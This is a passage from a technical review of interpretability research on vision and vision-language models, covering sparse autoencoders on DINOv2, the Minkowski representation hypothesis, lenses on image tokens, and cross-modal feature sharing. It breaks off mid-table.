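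Random directions provide a baseline for judging near-orthogonality. For 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, a typical pair has a cosine of about 0.04, and the largest cosine among the half a billion pairs is about 0.2. Fel and colleagues reduced the largest to 0.066 by using an algorithm to spread the directions as evenly as possible. A dictionary with many pairs well above 0.2 would count against the hypothesis. The whole distribution is more informative than the maximum, because a single near-duplicate pair is enough to violate the definition of near-orthogonality.

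The researcher usually sets the sparsity too, so the informative measurements are how much of the activation those features don't account for and whether some features are active on nearly every input.

### A dictionary of 32,000 directions

Fel and colleagues studied a version of DINOv2 with 261 tokens per image: 256 patches in a 16 × 16 grid, one summary token, and four register tokens. Register tokens belong to no patch and give the network spare room for information about the whole image. The researchers used 1.4 million ImageNet images to train an archetypal SAE, which keeps its directions within the range of real activations. The SAE had 32,000 directions, with eight active per token, and reconstructed over 88% of the variation in the activations.

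That result fits the hypothesis, since eight strengths preserve most of the information in 768 numbers. The directions also help explain linear probes. A probe computes w · x, and substituting Dz for x splits the answer into one contribution per direction. The 50 directions that contributed most to labelling the regions of an image were all active along the outlines of objects. Fel and colleagues also blurred, sharpened and warped images to see which changes affected the top 100 directions for estimating depth. They found three families of directions, which responded to perspective lines, shadows, and changes in fine detail.

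The arrangement of the directions fits the hypothesis less well. More pairs were strongly aligned than in a random dictionary, and the 32,000 directions were concentrated in a small part of the 768-dimensional space. Some pairs were nearly opposite, such as a direction for white shirts and one for black shirts.

The opposite pairs are the least troubling. An SAE's scores cannot be negative, so it needs two opposite entries to represent even a perfectly linear axis. The general alignment is harder to dismiss, though the SAE may have caused part of it. Its directions are averages of real activations, so they share whatever those activations have in common. Fel and colleagues also point out that an SAE reduces its loss by placing more entries where activations vary most. Neither of their baselines, random directions and evenly spread ones, controls for this. A better control would be to train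 the same SAE on artificial activations built from sparse, nearly orthogonal features but with DINOv2's overall pattern of variation.

Directions used for the same task were also more similar to each other than randomly chosen directions, which Fel and colleagues took as evidence that each task has its own small subspace. Some of this similarity comes from how the directions were selected. A direction ranks highly for a task partly because it aligns with the probe's weights, and directions that align with the same weights tend to be similar.

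Three of the 32,000 features were active across the whole dataset. They marked whether a token lay on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. The sparsity condition still holds with so few exceptions, and SAEs on language models also have always-active features.

Looking at single images did the most to suggest a new geometry. Fel and colleagues took the patch tokens of one image, found the three directions along which they varied most, and displayed each token's values along those directions as red, green and blue. The colours changed smoothly across each object and often shifted at its edges. A few dimensions accounted for most of the variation among the tokens.

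Fel and colleagues tested whether the colour maps were smooth because neighbouring patches have similar coordinates. They trained linear classifiers to identify each token's place in the grid. The classifiers were nearly perfect in early layers, but their accuracy fell sharply after layer 8, and by the last layers the position information had shrunk to about two dimensions. When they removed those dimensions, the colour maps stayed smooth.

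This rules out position as the whole cause, but the features could still be sparse directions. Neighbouring patches of a rabbit show similar fur in similar light. If "fur" and "shadow" were ordinary linear features whose strengths changed gradually over the animal, the tokens would also form a smooth, low-dimensional cloud.

### Features that activate away from what they represent

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important directions was active nearly everywhere except on the animal. It became inactive when the animal was removed from the picture, so it wasn't simply detecting background. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. To find out what drove them, they hid random parts of each image, using 8,000 masked versions per explanation, and found that the animal was the most important part for keeping the feature active.

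An Elsewhere feature is still a linear direction, so it does not count against the hypothesis. But it shows that naming a feature from the patches it highlights is unreliable. A labeller who saw only those patches would write "grass" or "background" for a feature that depends on a rabbit. To test for this, researchers can cover the object they think the feature depends on and check whether the activation disappears. The same problem can occur in text, where attention lets a feature on one word depend on a word several sentences earlier.

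Register tokens cause a related problem. Fel and colleagues averaged each feature's activation at each of the 261 token positions and measured how widely it was spread across them. Hundreds of features were active only on the registers, and one was active only on the summary token. Judging by their top images, the register features seemed to represent properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style, though these labels need the same tests as any others. An SAE trained without the registers will miss these features, and a heat map over patches can't show them.

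### From attention heads to convex regions

To explain the smooth clouds, Fel and colleagues start from how attention works. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of value vectors, one from each token in the image:

y = Σ αⱼvⱼ

The weights αⱼ are positive and sum to one, so the head's output y = Σ αⱼvⱼ lies in the convex hull of the value vectors vⱼ. This region is a line segment for two value vectors and a triangle for three that are not on one line. A matrix W then transforms y. Since W(Σ αⱼvⱼ) = Σ αⱼ(Wvⱼ), the corners of the region move but the weights stay the same. Finally, the layer adds the outputs of all its heads, so the sum lies in the Minkowski sum of their regions, which is the set of points you can get by adding one point from each region.

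For example, suppose one head takes a weighted average of a "fox" vector at (−2, 0) and a "rabbit" vector at (2, 0), and another takes a weighted average of "white" at (0, 1) and "brown" at (0, −1). Each head's output lies on a line segment, and the sum of the two outputs can be any point in a rectangle four units wide and two high, whose corners are the white fox, the brown fox, the white rabbit and the brown rabbit. If the first head puts three-quarters of its weight on "rabbit" and the second puts three-quarters on "brown", the animal part is (1, 0), the colour part is (0, −0.5), and the token is (1, −0.5).

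The Minkowski representation hypothesis applies this picture to a model's activations in general. Under this hypothesis, the model has groups of landmark points, called archetypes, and each activation is a sum of mixtures from a few of these groups. The weights within a group must sum to one, so in a group of animal archetypes, for example, a token can become more rabbit-like only by becoming less like the other animals. Under the linear hypothesis, a feature's strength can grow indefinitely without weakening other features. Fel and colleagues connect the Minkowski hypothesis to Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that human concepts are convex regions organised around prototypes.

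Steering would then have a natural stopping point. In the example, adding (1, 0) to the token gives (2, −0.5), which is fully rabbit and still mostly brown. Adding (3, 0) gives (4, −0.5), a point that no attention weights can produce, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering effects level off or reverse at high strengths. They recommend moving towards an archetype a instead of along an unlimited direction:

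x′ = (1 − t)x + ta, with t between 0 and 1

This keeps the edit inside the region but can also change other attributes. If the archetype is a white rabbit at (2, 1), moving the brown token all the way there changes its colour as well as its species. Changing only the species requires knowing which part of the activation came from which group.

Researchers cannot settle that from activations alone. The same rectangle would result if two heads each averaged (−1, 0) and (1, 0) while a third handled colour. Fel and colleagues prove that such decompositions are generally not unique, and conclude that recovering the parts requires the attention weights and earlier layers.

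This hypothesis, if true, would affect linear probes much less. In the example, a linear probe can exactly learn the rabbit's share of the animal mixture, which is (x₁ + 2)/4, where x₁ is the token's first coordinate. The methods most likely to fail are strong steering and those that treat an SAE's directions as the model's own units.

### How much of this the evidence supports

The statement about attention is proven, but it covers less than the hypothesis does. The value vectors come from the image's own tokens, so each image has its own regions. The hypothesis requires archetypes that stay the same across images, and the proof doesn't show that these exist. The proof also covers only attention and affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus an offset). A transformer adds each attention output to the existing contents of the residual stream, then passes the result through a nonlinear MLP,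 which can bend or fold a region.

Fel and colleagues describe their three measurements from DINOv2's last layer as "compatible evidence, not proof". All three are also compatible with image features being sparse linear directions.

Fel and colleagues compared straight lines between pairs of tokens with paths that stepped from one real token to its neighbours. The straight lines soon left the region where real activations lie. The stepping paths stayed close to it, but they had to, because they were made of real tokens. The straight-line result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex and so contains every line between two of its points. Fel and colleagues could reply that different tokens draw on different groups, which would leave gaps. Sparse directions would leave gaps too, because the midpoint between two tokens that each have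 eight active features, with none in common, has sixteen.

Next, they reconstructed each image's tokens as mixtures of ten archetypes, with lower error than the SAE. The comparison is uneven because the archetypes were fitted to each image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all of them. Ten points also span at most nine dimensions, so principal component analysis, which finds the best-fitting flat subspace, would do at least as well with nine components. The result therefore confirms that a single image's tokens occupy few dimensions, as the colour maps had suggested, but it is only weak evidence of convexity unless the archetypes' error is close to that of principal component analysis.

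Finally, the archetypes fell into groups that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts. These groups became visible after the archetypes were reordered by clustering, which can make groups appear even in noise. When Fel and colleagues looked at which SAE features were active together, they found no clear groups.

A more decisive experiment would be to steer activations towards a landmark and then past it, and compare the effect with that of equally large moves in other directions. An effect that peaked at the landmark would favour the new hypothesis, but a decline at large distances in every direction would not favour it, because any model can fail on activations far from those it normally produces.

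Nothing in the derivation is specific to images. Language models use the same softmax attention, so if attention alone produced this geometry, text transformers should have it too. Fel and colleagues cite work that found categories in language models arranged as the corners of polytopes, the many-dimensional counterparts of polygons. They also suggest that DINOv2's training encouraged mixtures because it repeatedly scored activations against two sets of 128,000 learned prototypes. A language model scores its final activations against a vocabulary in a similar way, so even this difference may be small. The smoothness within one input is more likely to be specific to vision, since adjacent patches often show the same surface while adjacent words usually mean different things. Running the same measurements on CLIP and on a language model would separate these explanations.

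A third hypothesis, between these two, is that a feature is a small subspace rather than a line or a bounded region. For example, a video model can represent direction of motion as a circle, which needs at least two dimensions. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast episode with Dan Balsam of Goodfire, describes a rabbit feature in vision models that has a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. An SAE would have to cover such a subspace with several similar directions, which could explain some of the alignment in the DINOv2 dictionary without invoking attention.

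### Whether single neurons are readable

Everything so far assumes that a network's own neurons are the wrong units to analyze. Anthropic (2023) argued this using InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, but Cammarata rejected that reading of the neuron in the October 2026 essay. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, the neuron detects V shapes, including a fox's pointed face and the spray from a fireboat, and round shapes suppress it.

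Leiphone reports that Cammarata also tested superposition directly by cutting one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. If superposition held, unrelated features should have shared the remaining neurons. Instead, each neuron detected a broader but coherent feature. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Retrained versions of the network remained interpretable across a 300-fold range of sizes.

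An earlier result on the same network conflicts with this. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the network's early layers and found curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons and that filled gaps in the known set. The SAEs also split some neurons with mixed responses into cleaner features. The two results could be compatible if neurons are coherent but coarse, and SAEs divide a broad curve neuron by angle. However, Leiphone says Cammarata found SAE features to be several times broader than the neurons. Applying both methods to the same layer, with the same measure of breadth, would show whether SAE features are narrower or broader than neurons.

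The tests of this claim on vision models used convolutional networks: InceptionV1, its improved versions and, in Leiphone's account, ConvNeXt. The November follow-ups concern language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that MLP neurons in language models are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Shone and Dunlap give an example of why a neuron's output matters as well as its inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to questions about a password-cracking program and to questions about the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle.

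That kind of check is harder on an image encoder because it has no full vocabulary for reading a neuron's contribution as a word. Most work on image features evaluates them by the pictures that activate them, the same method that made the "John" neuron look incoherent.

Two results on image transformers are compatible with Cammarata, although they may appear to conflict. Pach and colleagues found very low monosemanticity scores for CLIP's raw neurons, and Fel and colleagues found that DINOv2's directions were spread over many coordinates, only slightly less so than random directions. Both results concern the coordinates of an activation, whereas the neurons that Shone and Dunlap describe are inside the MLP. Each of those neurons adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, usually spread over many coordinates, so a readable MLP neuron can correspond to a spread-out direction.

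This suggests a test for DINOv2 that takes little compute. The model has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in all, slightly more than the 32,000 directions in the dictionary. A researcher could compare every direction with every neuron's output vector. If most directions closely matched a neuron, the SAE would have mostly rediscovered neurons, which are available without training an SAE and do not change between SAE training runs.

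Even if the neurons are readable, an explanation may need many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models must keep on each token for their loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings is understood, according to a Newsroom America report (2026) on the reaction to Cammarata's essay.

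## Reading image tokens inside a language model

Unlike an image encoder, the language model that receives its image tokens has a vocabulary, so researchers can use tools built for text to find out what the language model represents at a given patch's position.

The activations at image tokens usually depend on the image alone. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most current VLMs the image tokens come before the question, and each token can attend only to earlier ones. The activation at a patch showing a red traffic light is therefore the same whether the user asks about the light or the weather. It contains information that the model may or may not use when it processes later tokens.

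### The logit lens on image tokens

Two 2024 papers applied the logit lens to VLMs: *Towards interpreting visual information processing in vision-language models*, by Neo and colleagues, and *Interpreting and editing vision-language representations to mitigate hallucinations*, by Jiang and colleagues. According to Veikherman and colleagues, this line of work found that object names appear at the image tokens where the objects are and become easier to read in later layers. Jiang and colleagues also computed an "internal confidence", the highest probability that an object's name receives at any image token in any layer. A low value for an object mentioned in a caption suggests that the object is absent from the picture.

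*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the logit lens gives a sensible reading in 15 VLMs. The researchers showed GPT-5 each picture with a box around the patch and its neighbours, along with the lens's top five words. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the image. By this generous standard, 24% of image tokens were interpretable with the logit lens, averaged over models and layers.

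The readings were usually worst in early layers, as they are on text. The lens also tends to return the next word instead of the current one. For example, it returned "potato" at a patch containing the written word "couch".

Krojer and colleagues propose an alternative, LatentLens, which compares image tokens with words in context. They ran about 3 million image captions through the language model and stored the words' activations at eight layers. For each image token, the method finds the stored activations with the highest cosine similarity. For example, a patch from a church tower matched "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". With this method, 68% of tokens were interpretable, though only 33–35% were in two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

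Some of the improvement may come from the captions. They describe photographs, so even a poor match is likely to name something that could be in a picture, whereas the logit lens can return punctuation or part of a word. Scoring randomly chosen caption words with the same judge would measure this advantage.

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, kept the model's own vocabulary. They first identified the attention heads that VLMs use to transcribe written words. When they forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model output "feathers". Each head multiplies whatever it attends to by two fixed matrices, so they added up these products over the top 10% of heads:

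L = Σ W_O W_V

The "verbalization lens" computes softmax(W N(Lh)), which is the J-lens formula with L in place of J. It produces readable words from the first layer of the language model.

They also tested whether these readings matter to the model. Using an approximate inverse of L, they turned the words "ant" and "iPod" into directions v₁ and v₂, then edited every image token at every layer:

h′ = h − λv₁ + αλv₂

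Here λ measures how much of the "ant" direction the activation contains, so the edit does little to tokens without an ant. After the edit, Qwen3-VL-2B described a glossy, reddish-brown iPod resting on a plant stem. Across 256 pictures, such edits worked better than edits along the words' own output vectors. This is good evidence that the model uses the directions the lens reads.

A lens can also perform as well as a linear probe. Veikherman and colleagues took the image tokens inside an object's bounding box and measured, at each layer, what share of rival colours ranked below a given colour in the logit lens. They then combined the scores from all layers with a small classifier. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, a colour that was present scored higher than one that was absent 97% of the time, compared with 93% for linear probes and 79% for internal confidence. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method led probes by only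 two points for colour and had no lead for material. Like the probes, it needs labelled examples and a box around the object.

Veikherman and colleagues examined wrong answers about colour, material and shape. In an estimated 84% of LLaVA's errors and 70% of Qwen's, the image tokens contained the evidence for the right answer. Making the model attend more to the object corrected 25% of these errors, compared with 12% of the others. This difference supports the view that the model had the evidence but didn't use it, although three-quarters of these errors remained.

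### Sparse autoencoders trained on text

SAEs for language models often come with a description of each feature. If such an SAE could reconstruct image tokens from a few features, those descriptions would apply to images without extra work.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, built a VLM to test this. They connected CLIP to the language model Gemma-2-2B through a linear map and trained only the map, so the existing Gemma Scope SAEs still matched the language model. At each layer, they measured the SAE's reconstruction error on image tokens and the share of its features that were active. After discarding features active on many inputs, they also asked GPT-4o whether the description of any of the three most active features matched the image. For comparison, they gave Gemma the same information in words.

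In early layers, the SAEs reconstructed image tokens badly, used many features, and rarely produced a matching description. All three measures approached their values for text around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that the language model gradually maps visual information onto its own features.

Kravets and colleagues found the same late alignment in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the text SAEs fitted image tokens badly at every layer. The LLaMA model with DINOv2 as its encoder still scored 41.0 on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, close to the Gemma-2-2B model's 43.5. A language model can evidently use image tokens that a text SAE fits badly.

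Late alignment in Gemma could arise because the text comes to resemble the image tokens, which may themselves change little. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens change little from layer to layer, and that even at the input they most resemble text from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) replaced the image tokens at one layer with those from an earlier layer, and the captions kept nearly the same meaning. Replacing text tokens in the same way changed the meaning more as the gap between layers grew. None of these experiments used Gemma, so this explanation still needs to be tested there.

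Vector length may also contribute to text SAEs' poor reconstruction of early image tokens. Venhoff and colleagues measured squared error without dividing by the size of the activation, so doubling an activation and its reconstruction would quadruple the error. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), tokens that carry image content match text tokens in length in the middle layers, but not at the input. LatentLens uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, and this may partly explain why it can read these early tokens. Normalising the error would separate differences in length from differences in content.

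All these models attach a separate encoder to a language model. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) reports that the representations of image and text tokens are further apart in VLMs trained to generate images as well as text, so text SAEs may fit those VLMs worse.

### Training image tokens to fit

To make text SAEs work, Kravets and colleagues change the VLM. Their method, VISTA, adds a penalty when training the linear map between the image encoder and the language model:

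L = L_task + (1/|M|) Σ ‖SAEₗ(eₗ) − eₗ‖²

The task loss L_task is low when the model assigns a high probability to the correct caption or answer. The second term is the text SAE's reconstruction error, where eₗ is an image token's activation at layer l and M is the set of layers summed over. Kravets and colleagues used the first five layers, which gave much of the improvement in interpretability with the least loss of accuracy. They left the encoder, the language model and the SAEs unchanged.

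The matching rate is the share of images for which at least one of the three most active features has a description that fits. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, it rose about threefold on average. It was 63% on images like the training images and 58% on a set that included sketches, paintings and clip art. Rates with LLaMA were similar. The matching rate is better evidence than the lower reconstruction error, which the training directly rewards. But a broad description such as "animals" fits many pictures, so it would help to know how often the descriptions also fit the wrong image.

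The penalty's effect on accuracy varied by model. Each pair in the table gives the score without the penalty, then with it. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the image, and MME perception covers a range of visual tasks.

| Encoder and language model | GQA | POPE (F1) | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Gemma-2-2B | 43.5 → 42.1 | 72.5 → 74.9 | 942 → 881 |
| DINOv2, Gemma-2-9B | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.0 → 82.0 | 1,171 → 1,086 |
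| DINOv2, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 41.0 → 51.6 | 78.5 → 83.3 | 1,015 → 1,175 |
| CLIP, Gemma-2-9B | 49.6 → 44.2 | 82.5 → 77.0 | 1,198 → 1,042 |

VISTA is a reasonable option for a developer building a VLM who can accept these drawbacks. It is much less useful to an auditor who wants to know why a finished model misread an image, because the retrained model may make different mistakes for different reasons. In the LLaMA case, VISTA replaced image tokens that the text SAEs could not describe with ones they could, so we still don't know what the original tokens contained. The penalty also discourages the model from representing anything the text SAEs have no feature for, such as an unusual texture.

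Kravets and colleagues also tested whether text features could change the model's captions. In 100 photographs, they subtracted an object's feature from the patches it occupied, or added the feature of a different object. A language model scored each caption 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but the caption included invented details, and 2 if it worked without them. VISTA with DINOv2 averaged 1.43 for removal and 1.46 for replacement. The best results from SAEs trained on CLIP were 1.06 and 0.99.

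The reported gains of 35% and 47% are the relative increases in these average scores. For removal, VISTA failed on 4 pictures and the best competing method on 5, so nearly all the gain came from cleaner captions (47 against 11). For replacement, failures fell from 35 to 13.

These comparisons also mix the effect of VISTA with that of the encoder. When VISTA used CLIP, as the methods it was compared with did, it scored only 0.40 and 0.18 with the same language model. The DINOv2 model trained without the penalty is a fairer comparison, and it scored 0.22 for removal and 0.06 for replacement. The penalty seems to have made the text directions effective. However, both versions used the same steering strength, which would have less effect on longer vectors, so the unpenalised model might do better at a higher strength.

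Removing an object can also lead the language model to describe something else in its place. After Kravets and colleagues removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf sitting there.

### When a heat map points to the wrong patch

To steer one object, a researcher has to know which image tokens carry information about it. Kravets and colleagues checked this on 380 photographs with labelled objects. They kept features whose descriptions matched an object in the picture, and counted how often the feature's most active token lay inside that object's bounding box:

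| Encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 20% | 64% | 26% |
| I-JEPA | 70% | 72% | 77% |
| DINOv2 | 93% | 92% | 91% |

I-JEPA, like DINOv2, learned from images without captions. Kravets and colleagues attribute CLIP's low scores to its training, which rewards matching a whole image with its caption and does little to make the encoder keep information in the right place. The language model also matters, since CLIP's score more than triples when the larger Gemma model replaces the smaller one.

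Suppose a photograph of a cat on a couch has 256 image tokens, and the cat's bounding box covers 51 of them. At the Gemma-2-2B rates, the brightest patch on a heat map for a "cat" feature would fall inside the box in 93 of 100 such pictures with DINOv2 and 20 with CLIP. A patch chosen at random would do as well as CLIP, because the box covers a fifth of the picture.

In the other 80 pictures, the brightest patch might be on the couch or the wall. Attention inside the encoder can copy information about the cat to a token elsewhere, so a bright patch on the couch in the heat map doesn't necessarily mean that the feature represents upholstery or that the model has mistaken the couch for a cat. This copying would also explain why editing only the cat's patches in a CLIP-based model left the caption unchanged.

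*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports that only about 60% of image tokens carry content specific to the image. The rest stay nearly the same from one picture to the next, but some of them still attract attention from other tokens. A bright spot on an attention map at one of these tokens would reveal little about the corresponding image patch.

An object's own patches can still carry information about it when the heat map peaks elsewhere. In LLaVA-1.6, which also uses CLIP, Veikherman and colleagues could usually distinguish the lens scores inside an object's box from those outside it. The verbalization lens gave much rougher outlines. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap between its heat maps and the true object regions was only 0.19 out of 1, compared with 0.16 for the plain logit lens. Researchers should measure localisation on labelled images for their exact pair of encoder and language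 model before relying on heat maps.

### Activation oracles

Activation oracles take in activations much as a VLM takes in images. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a prompt format that accepts one or more activations from different sources. An image token's activation has the same dimension as a text token's in the same language model, so it would fit this format without any change to the method.

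Nobody appears to have published a test of an activation oracle on a VLM's image tokens, though one exists for a diffusion model. Results on text are mixed. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a short account of the original work, reports that oracles generalise far beyond their training data and can uncover knowledge that a model is hiding. But *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports difficulty getting much use out of them on a range of safety tasks, with some signal on tasks close to the training data. It also reports that it was very difficult to evaluate how well the oracles worked.

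Evaluating an oracle should be easier with images, because the right answer is often visible. A researcher could insert the activations from a patch of fur into the oracle and ask what the patch shows. The middle layers would be a sensible starting point, since image tokens most resemble text there. Repeating the question with activations from a different picture would show whether the oracle's answer depends on the activations. An oracle trained only on text activations might still need training on images, and captioned datasets could supply the answers.

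### How VLMs represent position

Reading the image tokens may not be enough to explain a model's answer about where things are. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs a photograph and its mirror image with the same question about left and right, then patched activations from the mirrored run into the original. Patching the image tokens changed the answer in early layers but had little effect later. Patching only the object words, such as "dog", changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. This suggests that the model copies an object's position from its image tokens to the word for it.

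To isolate this position code, Kang and colleagues placed computer-generated objects in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid over natural backgrounds. They asked the model about each object and recorded its activation at the object's name. Subtracting the object's average activation over all 16 cells removed most of what identified the object and left its position. Averaging the results over many objects gave one vector per cell. These vectors formed an approximate grid, with one direction for left and right and another for up and down.

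A simple explanation is that when the word "dog" attends to the dog's patch, it receives a linear copy of that patch's activation, which includes the patch's position.

Adding the code for the opposite side of the picture reversed the answer to left-or-right questions in about 64% of cases, the median over 11 VLMs. Random vectors of the same length reversed it in 29.5%. The code therefore affects the answer, but the high rate for random vectors shows that the edits were disruptive. According to the paper, each code was scaled to five times the length of the activation it modified.

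When Kang and colleagues added codes for different heights to an object's name, LLaVA-1.5's answers shifted between "front" and "behind" as well as between "above" and "below". Height and distance are somewhat correlated in photographs, but a model that relies on this correlation will make mistakes on images where it doesn't hold.

Kang and colleagues found a similar code for time in LLaVA-Video, using clips of eight frames. Adding the code for a later frame to an object's name made the model more likely to answer "after" than "before". Their experiments used simple questions and models of up to 14 billion parameters, so larger models or longer chains of reasoning may work differently.

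## Finding features shared by images and text

The task is to find features that are active for the same thing in both images and text. For example, an overseer may have found a feature that is active whenever a written prompt contains a password. That feature helps with an agent that reads screens only if it also responds to a password in a screenshot.

Much of the research uses CLIP and similar models, which learned by matching pictures with captions. Even so, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, image vectors resembled each other, as did text vectors, but an image vector and a text vector were on average almost perpendicular. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. CLIP can still match a picture to its caption because the right caption only has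 to be closer to the picture than the wrong ones are.

### How one concept becomes two features

In a toy model that represents each input as three numbers, the first is high for images, the second for text, and the third for giraffes in either form. A picture of a giraffe is (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the word "giraffe" is (0, 0.8, 0.6). An SAE can reconstruct both exactly by learning these two vectors as separate features, "pictured giraffe" and "written giraffe", and using one per input. It can also reconstruct both exactly by learning "image", "text" and "giraffe" and using two per input. An SAE limited to one feature per input will learn the two separate giraffe features, because a single direction halfway between them would leave a squared error of 0.32 on each input.

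A wide dictionary has room for separate image and text features for each concept. For 1,000 concepts, separate features take 2,000 entries, while shared features take 1,002, one for each concept plus one each to mark images and text. But sharing uses one of the k active features on every input to record whether the input is an image or a text.

Papadimitriou and colleagues describe another reason a shared feature can look specific to one modality. Suppose the giraffe feature leans slightly towards text, with the direction (0, 0.2, 0.98). It scores 0.75 on the word and 0.59 on the picture. If k other features score above 0.6 on the picture, TopK sets the giraffe feature to zero for the picture. The feature then looks like a text feature, although it points almost exactly along the giraffe axis.

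To measure the split, Papadimitriou and colleagues divided each feature's average activation on images by the sum of its averages on images and on text. A score of 1 means the feature is active only on images, and 0 means only on text. In all four models, nearly all of the total activation came from features scoring close to 0 or 1. They also varied the SAE's training data from five images per text to five texts per image. This changed how many features of each kind the SAE learned, but the most active ones stayed much the same, so an unbalanced dataset doesn't explain the split. However, many of the features' directions were poor at telling images from text when used as linear classifiers, as one would expect if TopK caused part of the split.

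Their "bridge score" links features across the split:

Bᵢⱼ = E[zᵢ z′ⱼ] (dᵢ · dⱼ)

Here zᵢ is feature i's activation on an image, z′ⱼ is feature j's activation on the matching caption, E is the average over pairs, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the two features' directions. The directions of the two giraffe features have a dot product of 0.36, so their score is 0.18 if their activations have an average product of 0.5. One image feature can have several text partners. Two features that are active on nearly everything can also score highly, so a high score only suggests a shared concept.

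### Whether the model or the SAE causes the split

An SAE should learn two features for a pictured giraffe and a written one if the model represents them along different directions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that models do represent shared concepts this way. They trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors, then looked for pairs of features whose activations correlated across pictures and their captions. In CLIP, the two "baseball" features had a correlation of 0.67, but their cosine distance (one minus the cosine) was 0.42. For "policeman" the distance was 0.50. In all four models they tested, even pairs with correlations above 0.8 were typically some distance apart.

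Some of this distance may come from SAE training, since retraining an SAE on the same activations can change its directions. Heavily used features are more stable. Papadimitriou and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.92 across seeds for the 512 most active of 4,096 features in SigLIP2. A fair baseline would be two SAEs trained only on images, with features paired by the same correlation rule.

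Lee and colleagues also prove that if there is a modality gap, at least one concept has different directions in images and text. The proof assumes that a picture and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. But captions leave things out, and concepts that appear only in the picture could also produce a gap.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, put more of the blame on the SAE. They assume that a truly shared concept has the same average squared activation in images and text, which they call Iso-Energy. Their training loss rewards the SAE when a picture and its caption activate the same features in similar proportions:

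L = L_SAE − β · (average cosine similarity of the two sets of activations)

On the smaller of two CLIP models, this made shared features account for more of the similarity between pictures and captions. The ratio of their contribution to that of single-modality features rose from 0.33 to 4.23. The SAE still reconstructed 83.7% of the variation, compared with 85.9% before. On five other models, the ratio rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. A few very active single-modality features remained, much like "image" and "text" in the giraffe example. Deleting the single-modality features nearly closed the gap. This barely affected retrieval on five of the six models, but recall fell by 0.125 on the smaller CLIP model.

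Their comparison of SAE designs without any penalty is stronger evidence that the SAE affects the ratio. With the same CLIP vectors, dictionary size and target sparsity, the ratio was 0.33 for the design they built on, 0.46 for an older design and 1.98 for TopK. This sixfold difference must come from the SAE rather than from CLIP.

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, also train on matched pairs, with a different penalty:

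Σ √(zᵢ² + z′ᵢ²)

The penalty for two activations of 1 is 1.41 if they fall on the same feature and 2 if they fall on different ones. During training, Kaushik and colleagues also disabled the same random set of features for a picture and its caption, so both had to be encoded with the remaining features. They then classified photographs by comparing the SAE activations of each picture with those of the class names. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 30.3% with a standard SAE to 37.3%, still far below the 68.6% achieved with CLIP's own vectors.

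Sharing features between images and text also helps when researchers name CLIP features by the nearest word. Kaushik and colleagues used such names to explain a linear probe for blond hair. The leading names from their SAE included "blonde woman" and "young blonde", while the standard SAE produced names such as "cactus" and "heron".

One theorem states that any fully split dictionary can be turned into one in which every image shares a feature with its caption. However, the new dictionary may need an extra entry for every image–caption pair in the data. Three million pairs could require three million extra entries, each of which might serve only one pair. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a dictionary of reusable shared concepts exists.

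Lee and colleagues tested both penalties against their own method, which keeps the two SAEs separate and pairs their features one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible. All the methods used the same number of parameters on CLIP:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
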